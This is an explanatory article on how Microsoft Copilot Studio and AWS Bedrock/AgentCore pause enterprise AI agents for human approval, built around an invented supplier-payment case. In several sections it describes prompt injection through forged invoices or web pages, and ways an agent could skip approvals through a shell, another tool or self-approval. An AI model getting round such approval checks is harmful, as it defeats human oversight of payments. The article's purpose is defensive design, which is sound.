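# Asynchronous human approval steps in enterprise AI agent workflows

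## What an approval step does

An approval step blocks an action in an automated process until someone decides on it. Companies have long used such steps for expenses and purchase orders. For example, an employee files a claim, and the company pays it after a manager signs. Software vendors now put the same step between an AI agent and the systems it can change. The approver is usually a person, though some products let an AI model fill the role. A person may be in a meeting or on leave when the request arrives, so the answer can come hours or days later. Such an approval is asynchronous, meaning that nobody waits for it in a live session and the software has to hold the unfinished action in the meantime. Microsoft, Amazon, ServiceNow and Salesforce all sell platforms on which large companies run agents, and each has its own way of involving a person.

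### Agents and tool calls

An enterprise agent is a program that uses a language model to do work in a company's own systems, such as reading invoices, updating records or sending payments. The model only produces text. Amazon Web Services' *AgentCore harness in now generally available* (2026) uses "harness" for the software around the model, which executes the tools, keeps track of the work so far and recovers from failures. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and the values to use, the harness executes that tool and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished.

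In that loop, the model outputs a tool call. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* shows one for a weather lookup. It contains a function name, a list of parameters with their types and values, and an identifier that links the later result to the call, and a call to make a payment has much the same structure.

Take an invented accounts-payable agent, which handles the bills that a company owes. An invoice for $7,200 comes in from a regular supplier. The agent matches it to a purchase order and proposes to pay it. Two days earlier, someone changed the supplier's bank details in the company's records. The proposed call is this:

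```
function:  pay_supplier_invoice
parameters:
  supplier_id      string   "SUP-20418"
  invoice_number   string   "INV-7731"
  amount           number   7200.00
  currency         string   "USD"
  bank_account     string   "ending 4471"
  payment_date     string   "2026-12-08"
invocation_id:     "b41c-09"
```

Every value in the tool call matches the company's records, including the invoice amount and the supplier's bank account. But the call doesn't show that the account was added to those records only two days ago. New bank details just before a payment are a familiar sign of invoice fraud, in which someone poses as the supplier to redirect the money. The supplier may also have simply changed banks. Telling the two apart usually requires phoning the supplier at a number the company had before the change.

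A tool call is a pending action after the agent has chosen the operation and its parameters but before software executes it. That interval can be very short. *Amazon Bedrock now supports server-side tool execution with AgentCore Gateway* (2026) describes a feature in which the platform executes a tool call when the model selects it, within a single request. This is convenient for looking up the weather, but if a person is to see a payment before it is made, something has to hold the call.

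### Why a workflow engine should hold the action

Companies want human approval because small error rates add up over many steps. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a keynote in which AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that an agent that goes wrong in 0.1% of steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 of them. (The exact figure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, assuming that errors are independent and that a single one spoils the job.) An approval step doesn't change the error rate, but it lets a person review the few steps that are hard to undo before the agent takes them.

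Approval steps cause delays. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that most businesses make a person review critical decisions, and that many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation because agents are constantly waiting. To address this, AWS released a service called Greenlight in preview in December 2026. It uses mathematical proof to check that an agent stays within rules the customer has written, so it can replace a reviewer only where somebody has thought of the relevant rule. For example, a spending limit would probably allow the $7,200 payment, while a ban on payments to recently changed accounts would stop it.

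The simplest way to add a pause is to write "ask a manager before paying" into the agent's instructions, but this works only if the model complies every time, including when it has just read an email or an invoice that a stranger wrote. A workflow engine avoids this dependence. It is ordinary software that executes a fixed sequence of steps and stores the progress of each run, which is one execution from trigger to end. Microsoft's *Introducing agent flows* similarly distinguishes an agent, which makes decisions as it goes, from an agent flow, which follows a predefined sequence. In one of its examples, the flow extracts data from an invoice, checks it against existing records and routes the invoice for approval. If the payment function comes after the approval in that sequence, and the agent has no other way to reach it, nothing written in an email can trigger the payment before it is approved.

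The workflow engine also handles long waits better than a live agent session does. In Cloudflare's guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a workflow can wait months or longer for an approval without keeping an agent running. AWS's guide *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that an agent whose code blocks while it waits for a reviewer can stop answering the platform's health checks, and the platform then ends the session in 15 minutes.

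Since June 2026, AWS has let customers use an agent's reasoning as one step in a workflow in Step Functions, its workflow engine, for instance to classify a document (AWS, 2026). The Korean news article *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원* (최, 2026) describes the reverse arrangement, introduced that November, in which the agent calls a whole workflow as a tool. For a customer refund, the agent chooses when to start the workflow and supplies the order number and the reason. Step Functions then runs the eligibility check, the manager's approval and the payout in the order the company set, and the agent cannot skip any of them.

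### The life of a request

Products differ in the details, but a request for approval goes through roughly the same seven steps everywhere.

1. The agent proposes an action. The model returns the payment call, and the software checks whether this kind of action needs approval. In the baseline that AWS recommends, reading data needs none and a low-risk change needs one reviewer, while financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need something stricter.

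2. The run pauses. Step Functions issues a callback token, an identifier that must come back before the run can continue, and stops there. This is the step that people most easily fake without meaning to. Bertram (2026), in *Azure Human Approvals*, describes three teams that all say they require human approval. One posts a card in Microsoft Teams that no workflow is waiting on. Another has a yes/no field that the calling service fills in by itself. Only the third has a run that stops before the tool call and resumes when an identified person decides. With either of the first two, the $7,200 could be gone before anyone had looked.

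3. The workflow routes the request. It passes the token to an approval application, by way of a message queue, an email or a web address, and the application puts the request in front of the finance manager or whoever else the maker (the person who built the workflow) chose. A request can go to several people at once. In Copilot Studio, according to Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)*, the maker picks whether the first response settles the matter or everyone must approve.

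4. The approver sees something. AWS advises customers to store the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences along with the proposed action, and to do so before the notification goes out. It lists showing the action alone as a common mistake that turns review into a formality. For the supplier payment, the action alone is the short block of parameters above, and a manager who saw only that would have no reason to refuse.

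5. The approver decides. The finance manager presses approve or reject, sometimes with a reason. In AWS's design the manager never touches the workflow engine: the approval application holds the credentials and sends the token back with the verdict. So the engine can tell that a valid token came back, but whether the manager was the one who pressed the button depends on how well the application checks who has signed in.

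6. The run resumes or ends. After an approval, the software should execute the call that the approver saw, and not ask the model for a fresh one that might differ. In one of Cloudflare's designs the software records the function and its arguments before it pauses, and executes that call on approval. Rejection works differently from product to product. In Copilot Studio a rejected stage ends the approval process by default. In the agent product of the software company Creatio, as Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation* explains, the agent receives a refusal and carries on without the tool, which leaves it free to propose something else. If nobody answers, a time limit usually settles the matter.

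7. The system keeps a record. AWS's list covers the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation to someone else. Real records can be thinner. The sample audit table in Cloudflare's guide has columns for the workflow, the decision, who made it, when, and an optional reason. It has none for the amount or the payee, so an auditor would have to find the workflow run itself to learn what the manager had approved.

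### Confirmation by the user, approval by someone else

Vendors use "human in the loop" for two arrangements that protect against different things. In the first, a confirmation, the agent pauses during a chat and asks the requester, the person it is acting for, whether to go ahead. In the second, the agent sends the request to someone outside the conversation, who answers when available. AWS, for example, recommends the confirmation features of Bedrock Agents for interactive use, where the end user is also the approver, and Step Functions for asynchronous work with separate reviewers.

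Suppose an accounts clerk asks the agent to pay the week's invoices. Asking the clerk to confirm the payments takes seconds and can catch a misunderstanding, such as a wrong amount or an invoice that was meant to wait. It is unlikely to catch fraudulent bank details, because a clerk who changed a supplier's bank details after believing a fraudulent email would confirm the payment too, as would a dishonest clerk. A second person might ask why the account is new. Accountants required a second person long before agents existed, under the rule of segregation of duties, which says that no one party may both initiate and authorize a transaction.

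Confirmations also tend to become less effective over time. In a roadmap entry of September 1, Microsoft (2026) announced a setting for Copilot Studio, planned for release that month. The setting pauses an agent before it uses a chosen tool and asks the person in the chat to approve, approve for the session, or deny. If approval for the session covers the whole tool, a clerk who gives it for a harmless $90 invoice has also let the $7,200 through. AWS accepts standing approvals like this for routine operations, but advises limiting each one to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource rather than a whole type of operation.

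### Rules that pause and models that ask

A fixed rule can trigger the pause. Once a maker turns on Microsoft's planned setting for a tool, every call to that tool pauses, regardless of the agent's instructions. Microsoft calls this a "deterministic guardrail" in its roadmap entry. A rule can also depend on the call's parameters. Microsoft's expense example sends amounts above $5,000 to a manager, and the same threshold would also pause the supplier payment.

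The alternative is to let the model decide when to request human help. A preview feature in Copilot Studio does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen, letting them email a human reviewer to request confirmation or more information. Microsoft warns customers not to rely on these requests as a fail-safe, because they depend on probabilistic model behavior and may fail to appear when a person would want a pause, or appear when nobody needs one.

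An attacker can make this worse by forging an invoice that says the treasury team has already verified the new account. A model that reads it may conclude that no approval is needed. AWS therefore holds that a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the request should not decide whether an action needs approval. It wants fixed logic to make the final decision, with a model's opinion as an optional input that the fixed logic checks again.

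Rules catch only what their author had in mind. With a threshold of $10,000, the supplier payment goes out without review. If the threshold is low enough, every invoice stops for approval, and tired reviewers approve whatever arrives, as AWS also warns. A model might flag an account that is two days old even when no rule mentions account age. A sensible compromise is probably to let the model add pauses but never remove one that a rule requires.

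### The four platforms

In Microsoft Copilot Studio, someone building an agent flow can add an approval step. The flow sends the request through the approval system of Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating office work, and waits for a response.

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building on language models, has a feature called return of control that can hand a pending action back to the customer's application and leave the application to find an approver. Amazon closed the original version of this product, Bedrock Agents, to new customers on July 30, 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, existing customers can keep using it with no planned end date, and its successor, AgentCore, has an equivalent way to pause.

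Many large companies use ServiceNow for IT support and to control changes to their systems. It can apply its existing approvals for that work to AI agents' actions.

Salesforce's Agentforce, which puts agents into sales and customer-service software, can escalate a conversation to a human representative, who then takes it over rather than approving an action.

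## How Copilot Studio and Power Automate pause an agent

In Microsoft's products, an approval step pauses a flow, but the agent that called the flow usually keeps running. Power Automate had approvals long before Copilot Studio had agents. A maker builds a cloud flow, a workflow that starts on a trigger such as a new email or a submitted form, and can add an approval as one of its steps. The maker writes a title and the details of the request and names the people who should get it. The run then stops until they answer in the Approvals app in Teams, in Outlook or on the Power Automate website.

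When the manager answers, the approval step returns the outcome as text and the run continues, even after a rejection. The maker therefore has to add a condition that tests the outcome and put the payment in the branch for approved requests. Without that condition, a payment placed after the approval step would go through even if the manager rejected the request.

### Stages and conditions

Only agent flows have a second, more elaborate approval step, called "Run a multistage approval". It is still in preview, and Microsoft says previews aren't meant for production use, which is a drawback if the step is needed to control payments.

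A multistage approval is a chain of stages. A manual stage sends a request to one or more people, much as a standard approval does, and an AI stage has a language model decide. By default, an approval moves the request to the next stage and a rejection ends the process. The maker can change this by placing a condition between two stages, which determines whether the request continues, jumps to another stage, or ends there as approved or rejected.

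Microsoft's expense example uses all of these. A model screens the claim first. If the claim passes and is for $5,000 or less, it is approved without human review. A larger claim needs approval from a manager, then goes to a second model that checks the budget, and then needs approval from the finance team. The same workflow applied to supplier invoices would have a well-known weakness of spending limits, since a fraudster who knew the threshold could split a $7,200 invoice into two for $3,600 to avoid human review.

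Conditions inside the approval can test only named inputs, not the flow's variables directly. The maker creates each input (text, a number or a yes/no value) and then maps a variable from the flow to it. For the invoice with the recently changed bank details, a rule such as "send to treasury if the account is less than 30 days old" works only if an earlier step in the flow has looked up the date of the change and the maker has mapped it to an input. Otherwise the conditions can test only the amount and the supplier name.

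A rejection ends the approval process but not the flow around it. Microsoft's training exercise *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)* places a notification step after the approval, so the employee hears about either outcome. The payment still needs its own condition, as with a standard approval. Microsoft's *Human in the loop* gives a limit of 50 new approval requests per flow in 60 seconds, so a flow processing a month-end batch of several hundred invoices would have to spread out its requests.

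### Why a chat cannot wait

None of this causes trouble when an event starts the flow. If the flow starts when an invoice arrives in a mailbox, for example, no user is waiting for a response while the manager decides whether to approve it.

In a chat, however, an agent that calls a flow as a tool can't continue until the flow returns a value, and Copilot Studio limits that wait. Microsoft's list of error codes gives the limit as 100 seconds, after which the person in the chat gets an error called FlowActionTimedOut. Microsoft's *Combining Agent Flows with Agents*, a guide to common problems, also gives 100 seconds, but the expense exercise and Microsoft's documentation on asynchronous responses give two minutes. Makers should probably plan for the shorter limit.

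The difference hardly matters for a human decision. The guide's example is a manager who might approve in two minutes or in two days, and it concludes that an agent can't run a multistage approval synchronously from a chat. If a maker tries it anyway, a clerk who sees an error message may well ask again, which can send the manager a second request for the same invoice.

### Answering early and calling back

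The guide's workaround is to split the flow in two at the step called "Respond to the agent". Everything above that step has to finish within the limit, and everything below it can take as long as the flow itself is allowed to run. For a supplier payment it goes like this:

1. The clerk asks the agent to pay an invoice. The agent calls the flow and passes along the invoice number and the ID of the current conversation.
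2. The flow does its quick work, such as finding the invoice, and responds to the agent.
3. The agent tells the clerk that the request has gone for approval. The clerk can ask about something else or close the window.
4. The flow sends the approval request and waits, for days if necessary.
5. After the decision, the flow uses a step called "Execute Agent" to send the agent a message with the outcome, together with the conversation ID from the first step.

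Microsoft describes the last step as a new, independent invocation. The agent's first run ended when it replied to the clerk, so there is no paused reasoning to resume. The second run has the agent's instructions and the message from the flow, but it is less clear how much of the earlier chat comes with the conversation ID. The guide says that the ID lets the new session be correlated with the old one, while Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, a blog post about a Microsoft documentation page from August, says that passing the ID back continues the conversation. It would be unwise to build a payment process that relies on the second run having the earlier chat.

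Anything the second run needs should therefore be in the message. If the clerk had said "pay this one, but hold the other until the credit note arrives", a callback that says only "approved" might lose the second half. Microsoft's expense exercise has a gap of this kind. It tells the AI stage to state every reason for rejecting a claim, but the message that later goes to the agent contains only the outcome, the amount, and the employee's name and email address. The agent can tell the employee that the claim failed and has nothing to say about why. (The exercise doesn't pass a conversation ID at all. The agent sends an email, and its activity log shows a second run marked "Automated".)

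The maker also has to decide whether the agent or the flow makes the payment. If the flow reports the approval and the agent then calls a payment tool, the approval loses most of its value, because the model would write a new tool call after the approval and could also call the tool without any approval. Worse, the agent would be acting on a text message that reports an approval, and a user in the chat might be able to type a convincing copy. If the flow makes the payment itself and calls the agent back only to report it, a forged message can at worst produce a false notification.

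The callback also works only with agents on a certain harness. Copilot Studio has a standard harness for rule-based agents and a newer one for agents that plan their own way through a task. Microsoft (2026) renamed the newer one from the GitHub Copilot harness to the Microsoft Copilot harness on October 28. Gomez reports that the connector containing "Execute Agent" can reach only agents on the standard harness, and that agents on the newer one don't appear in the list. To call one of these, the maker has to put an agent node inside a Copilot Studio workflow, the newer harness's counterpart to an agent flow. Some companies will run into this restriction in the case discussed here, because Microsoft's *New and improved GitHub Copilot harness agent skills and richer context* gives an accounts-payable agent that routes exceptions for approval as an example of what the newer harness suits.

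An agent node can also make a workaround unnecessary. The flow starts when the invoice arrives and gives an agent one step, such as reading the invoice. It waits for the result, then goes on to the approval. No chat is open, so the 100-second limit on a flow's reply to an agent doesn't apply. This is probably the better design for invoices that arrive by email. The callback pattern makes more sense when a person starts the request in conversation, as with expense claims.

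### The asynchronous-response setting

Since May 2026, Microsoft has offered a built-in alternative to the callback. Microsoft's *Asynchronous response support for agent flows* describes a switch in the settings of the "Respond to the agent" step that lets the flow run past two minutes and still return its response to the agent when it finishes, so the maker doesn't have to build the second call by hand. The feature works only in environments (separate workspaces for a company's Microsoft apps and data) that run on Microsoft's new infrastructure.

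The late response has limits that matter more for approvals than for slow database queries. Microsoft fully supports it in Teams. Other channels may work, but Microsoft hasn't formally tested them, and Microsoft 365 Copilot and telephone agents don't support it. If the user writes again before the flow has finished, the flow still runs to completion, but the agent answers the newer message without waiting for the result. An earlier version of the documentation said that the agent responds *only* to the latest request, which suggests that the result might never reach the chat. During a two-day approval the clerk will almost certainly write again. Sending the outcome by email as well takes little effort and avoids the problem.

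In an environment without the feature, the agent may receive a "flow completed" response immediately, while the flow is still running. In an approval flow, the agent could then tell the clerk that the invoice has been approved before the manager has opened the request.

Microsoft's older guide to common problems appears to contradict this. It says the same switch must be off, or the flow won't appear among the tools that an agent can call synchronously. The two pages most likely describe different generations of the product. Microsoft labels the guide as covering classic agents and wrote its advice for flows that have to answer while the agent waits, whereas the newer documentation covers environments where a late answer can still be delivered. The same explanation probably applies to a smaller conflict. The guide says that a flow without a "Respond to the agent" step won't appear as a tool,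 while the newer documentation tells makers to remove that step if they want the agent to reply immediately.

Neither page mentions the other, so a maker has to find out which one applies. A quick test is to turn the switch on, check that the flow is still in the agent's list of tools, and run a flow that only waits three minutes before responding.

### Asking for data instead of a verdict

An approval returns a yes or a no. When an agent flow needs other information from a person, it can use the "Request for information" step, also in preview. According to Microsoft, the run pauses and the people chosen by the maker receive an email with a form. The form can ask for text, numbers, dates, email addresses or yes/no answers, and the maker can restrict choices with drop-down lists and make each field optional or required. If several people receive the form, the first response counts. The run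 then resumes, and later steps can use the answers as ordinary values.

In Microsoft's examples, an insurance assessor supplies a repair estimate and a lawyer comments on a contract clause. The step also suits the supplier payment. A manager can press "approve" without phoning anyone, but it is harder to skip the call when the form requires the number called, the name of the person who answered and the last four digits of the account they confirmed. A determined person can still invent the answers. The flow can also compare the digits with the account it is about to pay.

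The run continues once someone submits the form, even if they typed "do not pay this" in the text field, so the maker has to add a condition that turns the answers into a decision. Makers can also add a request for information to an agent as a tool (Microsoft, 2025). The 100-second limit also applies there when the agent is in a live chat, so the request needs the same split between a quick reply and a long wait.

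### The supplier payment in an agent flow

These parts are enough to handle the $7,200 invoice from the previous section. The sketch below is one way to build it, with the callback pattern and a clerk who starts the request in a chat:

```
1  When an agent calls the flow     invoice_number, conversation_id
2  Look up invoice and supplier     amount 7200, account 4471,
                                    account changed 2026-12-02
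3  Respond to the agent             "Sent for approval. Not paid yet."
4  If the account is under 30 days old:
     Request for information        to treasury: number called,
                                    last four digits confirmed
     If the digits are not 4471, skip to step 7
5  Run a multistage approval        over 5000: finance manager
6  If the outcome is Approved:
     check the account again, then pay
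7  Execute Agent                    outcome, invoice number, reason,
                                    conversation_id
```

On Friday, December 4, the clerk asks the agent to pay invoice INV-7731. The agent passes the flow only the invoice number and the conversation ID, and the flow gets the rest from the company's own records. The inputs are limited because, according to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*, the agent fills in a flow's inputs with AI by default. If it filled in the amount and the bank account, a misread invoice, or one with hidden instructions, could put wrong values into both the approval request and the payment. When the model supplies only an invoice number, the worst mistake is to pick the wrong invoice, which the manager has a fair chance of noticing. The maker can set the conversation ID to a fixed system value so that the model doesn't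 supply it.

The flow responds within a few seconds, and the clerk goes home. Treasury gets the form because the account changed on Wednesday, and someone there calls the supplier at the number in last year's contract. If the supplier doesn't recognize the new account, the digits on the form won't match, the flow skips the approval and the payment, and the clerk learns that treasury stopped the invoice. If the supplier confirms the new account, the request goes to the finance manager, who approves it on Monday.

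The manager approved a payment to the account ending 4471, but three days have passed, so the flow has to check the account again before it pays. If someone changed the record over the weekend and the finance system pays whatever account is on record, the money goes to an account that nobody approved. Adding one condition to the flow lets it compare the approved account with the one on record.

Each action in an agent flow authenticates through its own connection, and Microsoft notes that changing the agent's credentials setting doesn't alter those connections. This is a nuisance for makers who don't know about it, but it is useful here. The maker can give the payment step a connection that is allowed to pay and withhold that permission from the clerk and the agent, so that both can make payments only through the flow.

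### Pausing at the tool call

Building a flow for every sensitive action is a lot of work, and Microsoft has been adding ways to stop an agent at the tool call. Copilot Studio already had the "Ask the end user before running" setting, which Microsoft recommends for regulated fields and for changes made on the user's behalf. The newer option is the per-tool switch mentioned earlier, which offers three choices: approve, approve for the session, or deny.

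According to a third-party copy of Microsoft's roadmap entry, approval is set separately for each tool in each agent, so a maker who adds the same payment tool to a second agent would have to turn approval on there too. The request describes the agent's intended action and appears where people use the agent, such as Teams or Microsoft 365 Copilot. The entry mentions no way to send the request to someone else, so the person chatting with the agent appears to be the one who answers it. That would make the setting a confirmation rather than an independent approval, even though Microsoft's examples include payments.

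It is unclear whether the switch has reached customers. The September entry listed it as "in development" but described it in the present tense. A company that wants to rely on the switch should first check for it in its own environment.

Agents on the newer harness have a different mechanism, called hooks, which was released in preview at the end of September. A hook runs a workflow every time a certain event occurs. In a later *Copilot Studio* post, Gomez (2026) explains that there are six such events, and only the one just before a tool call can block anything. The workflow receives the tool's name and the values for the call, and can allow the call, change the values or deny the call. If it denies the call, the model receives the reason. In the post's example, a hook blocks email to recipients outside the company and suggests that the agent offer a draft instead.

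Putting a human approval inside such a hook would be a serious mistake, because hooks fail open. If the workflow fails, takes too long or returns something unreadable, the agent continues as though there were no hook. An approval request inside the hook would hold the payment only until the time limit, after which the tool call would go ahead without the manager's answer. A hook can safely refuse a tool call at once. For example, it could deny every direct payment and instruct the model to submit the invoice to the approval flow. Even so, Microsoft's documentation advises against making a hook the only safeguard for a critical business rule, and Gomez suggests pairing it with limits in the system it protects.

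### When the model decides to ask

Copilot Studio's computer-use agents are useful for old software that can only be operated through its screen, but they make it harder to place a pause. If an agent pays through a payment function, the payment is a single tool call with named parameters, which is a convenient place to pause. On a bank's website, the payment is one click among perhaps fifty, all within one use of the computer-use tool. A per-tool approval would probably stop the agent only once, before it had opened the site, when the reviewer would have nothing to check.

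In Microsoft's human supervision feature, also in preview, the model determines when to pause for a reviewer. The reviewer replies to the agent's email with text, or with "Yes" or "No" if the question is whether to proceed, and can also answer in the agent's activity log. The work stays paused until the reviewer answers, and stops if no answer arrives by the time given in the email.

The agent does pause once it has sent a request to a reviewer, but it may not send one, so Microsoft tells customers not to treat the feature as a fail-safe. No rule requires the model to always ask before pressing "Pay", and a forged invoice or hidden instructions on a web page or in a screenshot could presumably stop it from asking. The model may also ask for information it shouldn't have, so Microsoft tells reviewers not to send passwords or card numbers in their replies.

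If a company can only make the supplier payment through its bank's website, it could have the bank enforce the limit. Many business accounts let one login prepare a payment and require a different one to release it. If the agent has only the first login, it can fill in the form, but the $7,200 stays in the account until a person with the second login releases it.

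## How Amazon Bedrock hands a pending action back to the application

Amazon Bedrock's return of control stops the agent from executing an action and gives the details to the customer's own application, the program that passed the user's message to the agent. Unlike Copilot Studio, it does not supply an approval request or a flow that waits for the answer, so what happens next depends on how the customer wrote that application.

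Return of control belongs to Bedrock Agents, the older of Amazon's two agent products. An agent there has action groups, which are sets of related functions it can call. A developer normally links each group to a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on demand, and Bedrock runs it whenever the agent calls an action. If the developer sets the group to return control instead, Bedrock runs nothing. Adapted from the sequence in AWS's documentation, the supplier payment would go like this:

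1. The clerk asks the agent to pay invoice INV-7731, and the application passes the message to Bedrock.
2. The agent picks the payment action and fills in its parameters. If a required value is missing, it asks the clerk.
3. Bedrock sends the application the name of the action, the parameters and an invocation ID, and the agent stops there.
4. The application does whatever its developer programmed. It might ask the finance manager and then pay.
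5. The application sends the result to Bedrock under the same invocation ID, action group and function name.
6. The agent carries on from that result, for instance by telling the clerk that the invoice has gone out.

In shortened form, Bedrock's response in step 3 is:

```
"returnControl": {
  "invocationInputs": [{
    "functionInvocationInput": {
      "actionGroup": "SupplierPayments",
      "function": "pay_supplier_invoice",
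      "parameters": [
        {"name": "invoice_number", "type": "string", "value": "INV-7731"},
        {"name": "amount", "type": "number", "value": "7200.00"},
        {"name": "bank_account", "type": "string", "value": "ending 4471"}
      ]
    }
  }],
  "invocationId": "b41c-09"
}
```

And this is the application's reply in step 5:

```
"sessionState": {
  "invocationId": "b41c-09",
  "returnControlInvocationResults": [{
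    "functionResult": {
      "actionGroup": "SupplierPayments",
      "function": "pay_supplier_invoice",
      "responseBody": {"TEXT": {"body": "Paid on December 7."}}
    }
  }]
}
```

The result is plain text, and the agent treats it as true. If the application reports that a payment went through and the bank later refuses it, the agent will tell the clerk that the supplier has the money. After a rejection, the application should return text that clearly states the rejection, or the agent may propose the payment again.

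Bedrock Agents sessions expire after a set idle time, so an application that waits from Friday to Monday for a manager's approval should keep its own copy of the pending call and be ready to start a new session.

### User confirmation

Bedrock Agents has a second way to pause, called user confirmation, which the developer turns on for a particular action. When the agent selects that action, the application shows the user a question, and the user answers CONFIRM or DENY. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends it as a defense against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in data that the agent reads. AWS warns that the agent will follow instructions contained in a document or a tool's output.

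AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* compares the two features, which differ mainly in these respects:

| | User confirmation | Return of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who executes the action | The agent, after a CONFIRM | The customer's application |
| Can a person edit the parameters? | No | Yes, if the application offers a form |
| What the setting covers | One action | Every action in the group |

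The last row affects how a developer should group actions. If looking up an invoice and paying one are in the same group, return of control applies to both, and the application has to execute every harmless lookup as well. Putting the payment in its own group is easier.

### Three days become a hundred

AWS demonstrates both features with a human resources agent that books time off. With user confirmation, an employee who asks for three days off sees the request and two buttons. With return of control, the employee gets a form showing the number of days and the start date, and can correct either before submitting.

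Unlike the buttons, the form lets the employee change a value after the agent has checked it. Suppose the employee has five days left and asks for three. The agent checks the balance, finds it sufficient and returns control. The employee then changes 3 to 100. The agent can't check the balance again before the application submits the request, so only the application's own validation can stop it.

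A payment form would have the same weakness if it let the finance manager edit the amount or the account. A typing slip could turn $7,200 into $72,000 after the invoice had passed every check. A manager who changes the bank account is both proposing and approving the payment. It is probably safest to treat any edit as a new request that goes through all the checks again, or to make the form read-only and let the manager reject the payment with a comment.

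### A pause is not an approval

Return of control does not require the application to ask a person. In AWS's weather example, the application looks up the Seattle forecast the agent needs and sends it back without anyone's approval. An application that paid the $7,200 as soon as Bedrock's response arrived would also be using the feature correctly, and its reply to Bedrock could be identical to the one it would send after a careful review.

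AWS nevertheless lists return of control among its human-in-the-loop patterns, with some justification. Bedrock will not execute the action, so the developer can add an approval step that the model can't skip, whatever it has read. But AWS also notes that the pattern relies on the application to provide the approval screen and any time limit or escalation. The protection covers only the action group that has the setting. If another group contains a Lambda function that can make payments, the agent can use that one.

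With user confirmation, Bedrock waits for a CONFIRM, but the application fills in the field that carries it, so a careless developer could write an application that always confirms. One of Bertram's three teams made much the same mistake. With either feature, Bedrock can show only that the agent paused, so someone who wants to know whether a person approved a payment has to examine the application.

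### Inline functions in AgentCore

Companies new to Bedrock Agents can no longer choose return of control, because Amazon has closed the product, now called Bedrock Agents Classic, to new customers. An AWS account keeps access only if it used the product in the past 12 months, and AWS makes no exceptions. A company that opens a new account for a project therefore can't create these agents there, even if it already runs them in other accounts. Existing agents keep working, but AWS has frozen the list of models they can use and plans no new features.

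The replacement is the inline function, a type of tool in the AgentCore harness. The developer gives the tool a name, a description and a list of inputs, but no code for Amazon to run. When the model calls the tool, the harness pauses and returns the call to the application, which executes it and sends back the result with the same tool-call ID and session ID. Each inline function is a separate tool, so the developer doesn't have to sort actions into groups.

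AWS has since tightened the rules for resuming. In its earlier documentation, *Connect to tools*, the harness didn't save the pending call, so the application had to send back both the agent's call and the result. AWS explained that a saved call would corrupt the session if nobody answered it. In the newer documentation, *Tools*, the harness stores the original call and ignores any copy the application sends. It also refuses duplicate, stale or replayed results. This is an improvement for payments, because under the old design a faulty application could presumably have returned a call for $2,700 with the result for $7,200, leaving the agent with a false record of what it had asked for.

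None of this ensures that a person approves the action either. In AWS's own example, approval depends on the model choosing to call `approve_purchase`, an inline function described as a request for human approval. The agent is told to find a keyboard under $200 and request approval. If it also had a tool that placed orders, it could order the keyboard without calling `approve_purchase`.

For the supplier invoice, the developer should make the payment itself the inline function. The agent then has to hand the call to the application, provided it has no other way to pay. It may well have one by default, because the harness gives every agent a shell for running commands unless the developer restricts the list of allowed tools. An agent with a shell and a working password for the finance system could pay the invoice without calling the payment function.

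Customers who write their agents in code can attach an approval request to the tool. Classmethod's *I tried out the Human in the Loop handler for Strands Agents* describes a handler for one agent framework. It lets tools that are already trusted run. For other tools, the handler itself requests a person's approval, then executes or cancels the call according to the answer. By default it interrupts the agent so that the answer can come from outside, for example from Slack. The developer still decides who receives the request.

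### Can a gateway rule require an approval?

AWS has one feature, temporal policies, that can block an action until it is approved. Introduced in August 2026, the policies apply at the AgentCore gateway, a checkpoint between agents and a company's tools, and can take into account earlier events in a session. The gateway is outside the agent's code, so a misled agent can't switch the policies off.

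AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a rule that permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same stock and the same number of shares within the past hour. Adapted to the supplier payment, it might read:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PaySupplierInvoice",
  resource
) when temporal {
  formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"CheckApproval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
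    input.invoice: context.input.invoice,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    input.account: context.input.account,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The company would write the `CheckApproval` tool, which would check the approval application's records and return "true" only if a manager had approved that invoice, amount and account. If the agent then tried to pay a different account, the gateway would refuse. As written, the rule would let the agent pay the same invoice twice within 24 hours, so it needs one more condition before anyone uses it.

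The platform can require an approval event but can't tell whether a person triggered it. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example of one-time approval in which the "approval" that unlocks a transfer is an account balance lookup, which an agent can perform without human help. The example is only meant to illustrate the syntax, but the gateway would enforce that rule as strictly as any other.

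AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a private bank that requires a fresh approval for each trade over $25,000. The bank's rule checks for a call to `approve_trade` whose *input* contains the status "approved". The caller supplies that input, so an agent that can call the tool could approve its own trade. The rule also doesn't compare the stock or the amount, so an approval meant for one trade would release a different one. The share-sale rule avoids both problems by checking the tool's output and the details of the sale.

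At the private bank, the advisor the agent is working for is also the approver, so the requester confirms their own request. A separate approver is harder to accommodate because AWS keeps a separate history for each user, even when two users use the same session ID. If the finance manager approved the payment under their own name, AWS would record the approval in the manager's history, and the clerk's payment would stay blocked. In the sketch above, the agent's own session therefore looks up the manager's decision.

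The history goes back at most 24 hours, which is enough if the agent runs `CheckApproval` shortly before it pays, even if the manager took three days to answer. The rules cover only calls that pass through the gateway, so they don't apply to an inline payment function if the application pays the bank directly.

### Waiting for a third party in Step Functions

Step Functions, with the callback token introduced earlier, is a better fit for a finance manager who answers on Monday. A Step Functions workflow is a series of states, and one kind of state issues the token and waits. Serverless Land's *Wait for callback* describes the pause as indefinite, although a developer can set a limit. The workflow continues only when a program returns the token by calling SendTaskSuccess or SendTaskFailure.

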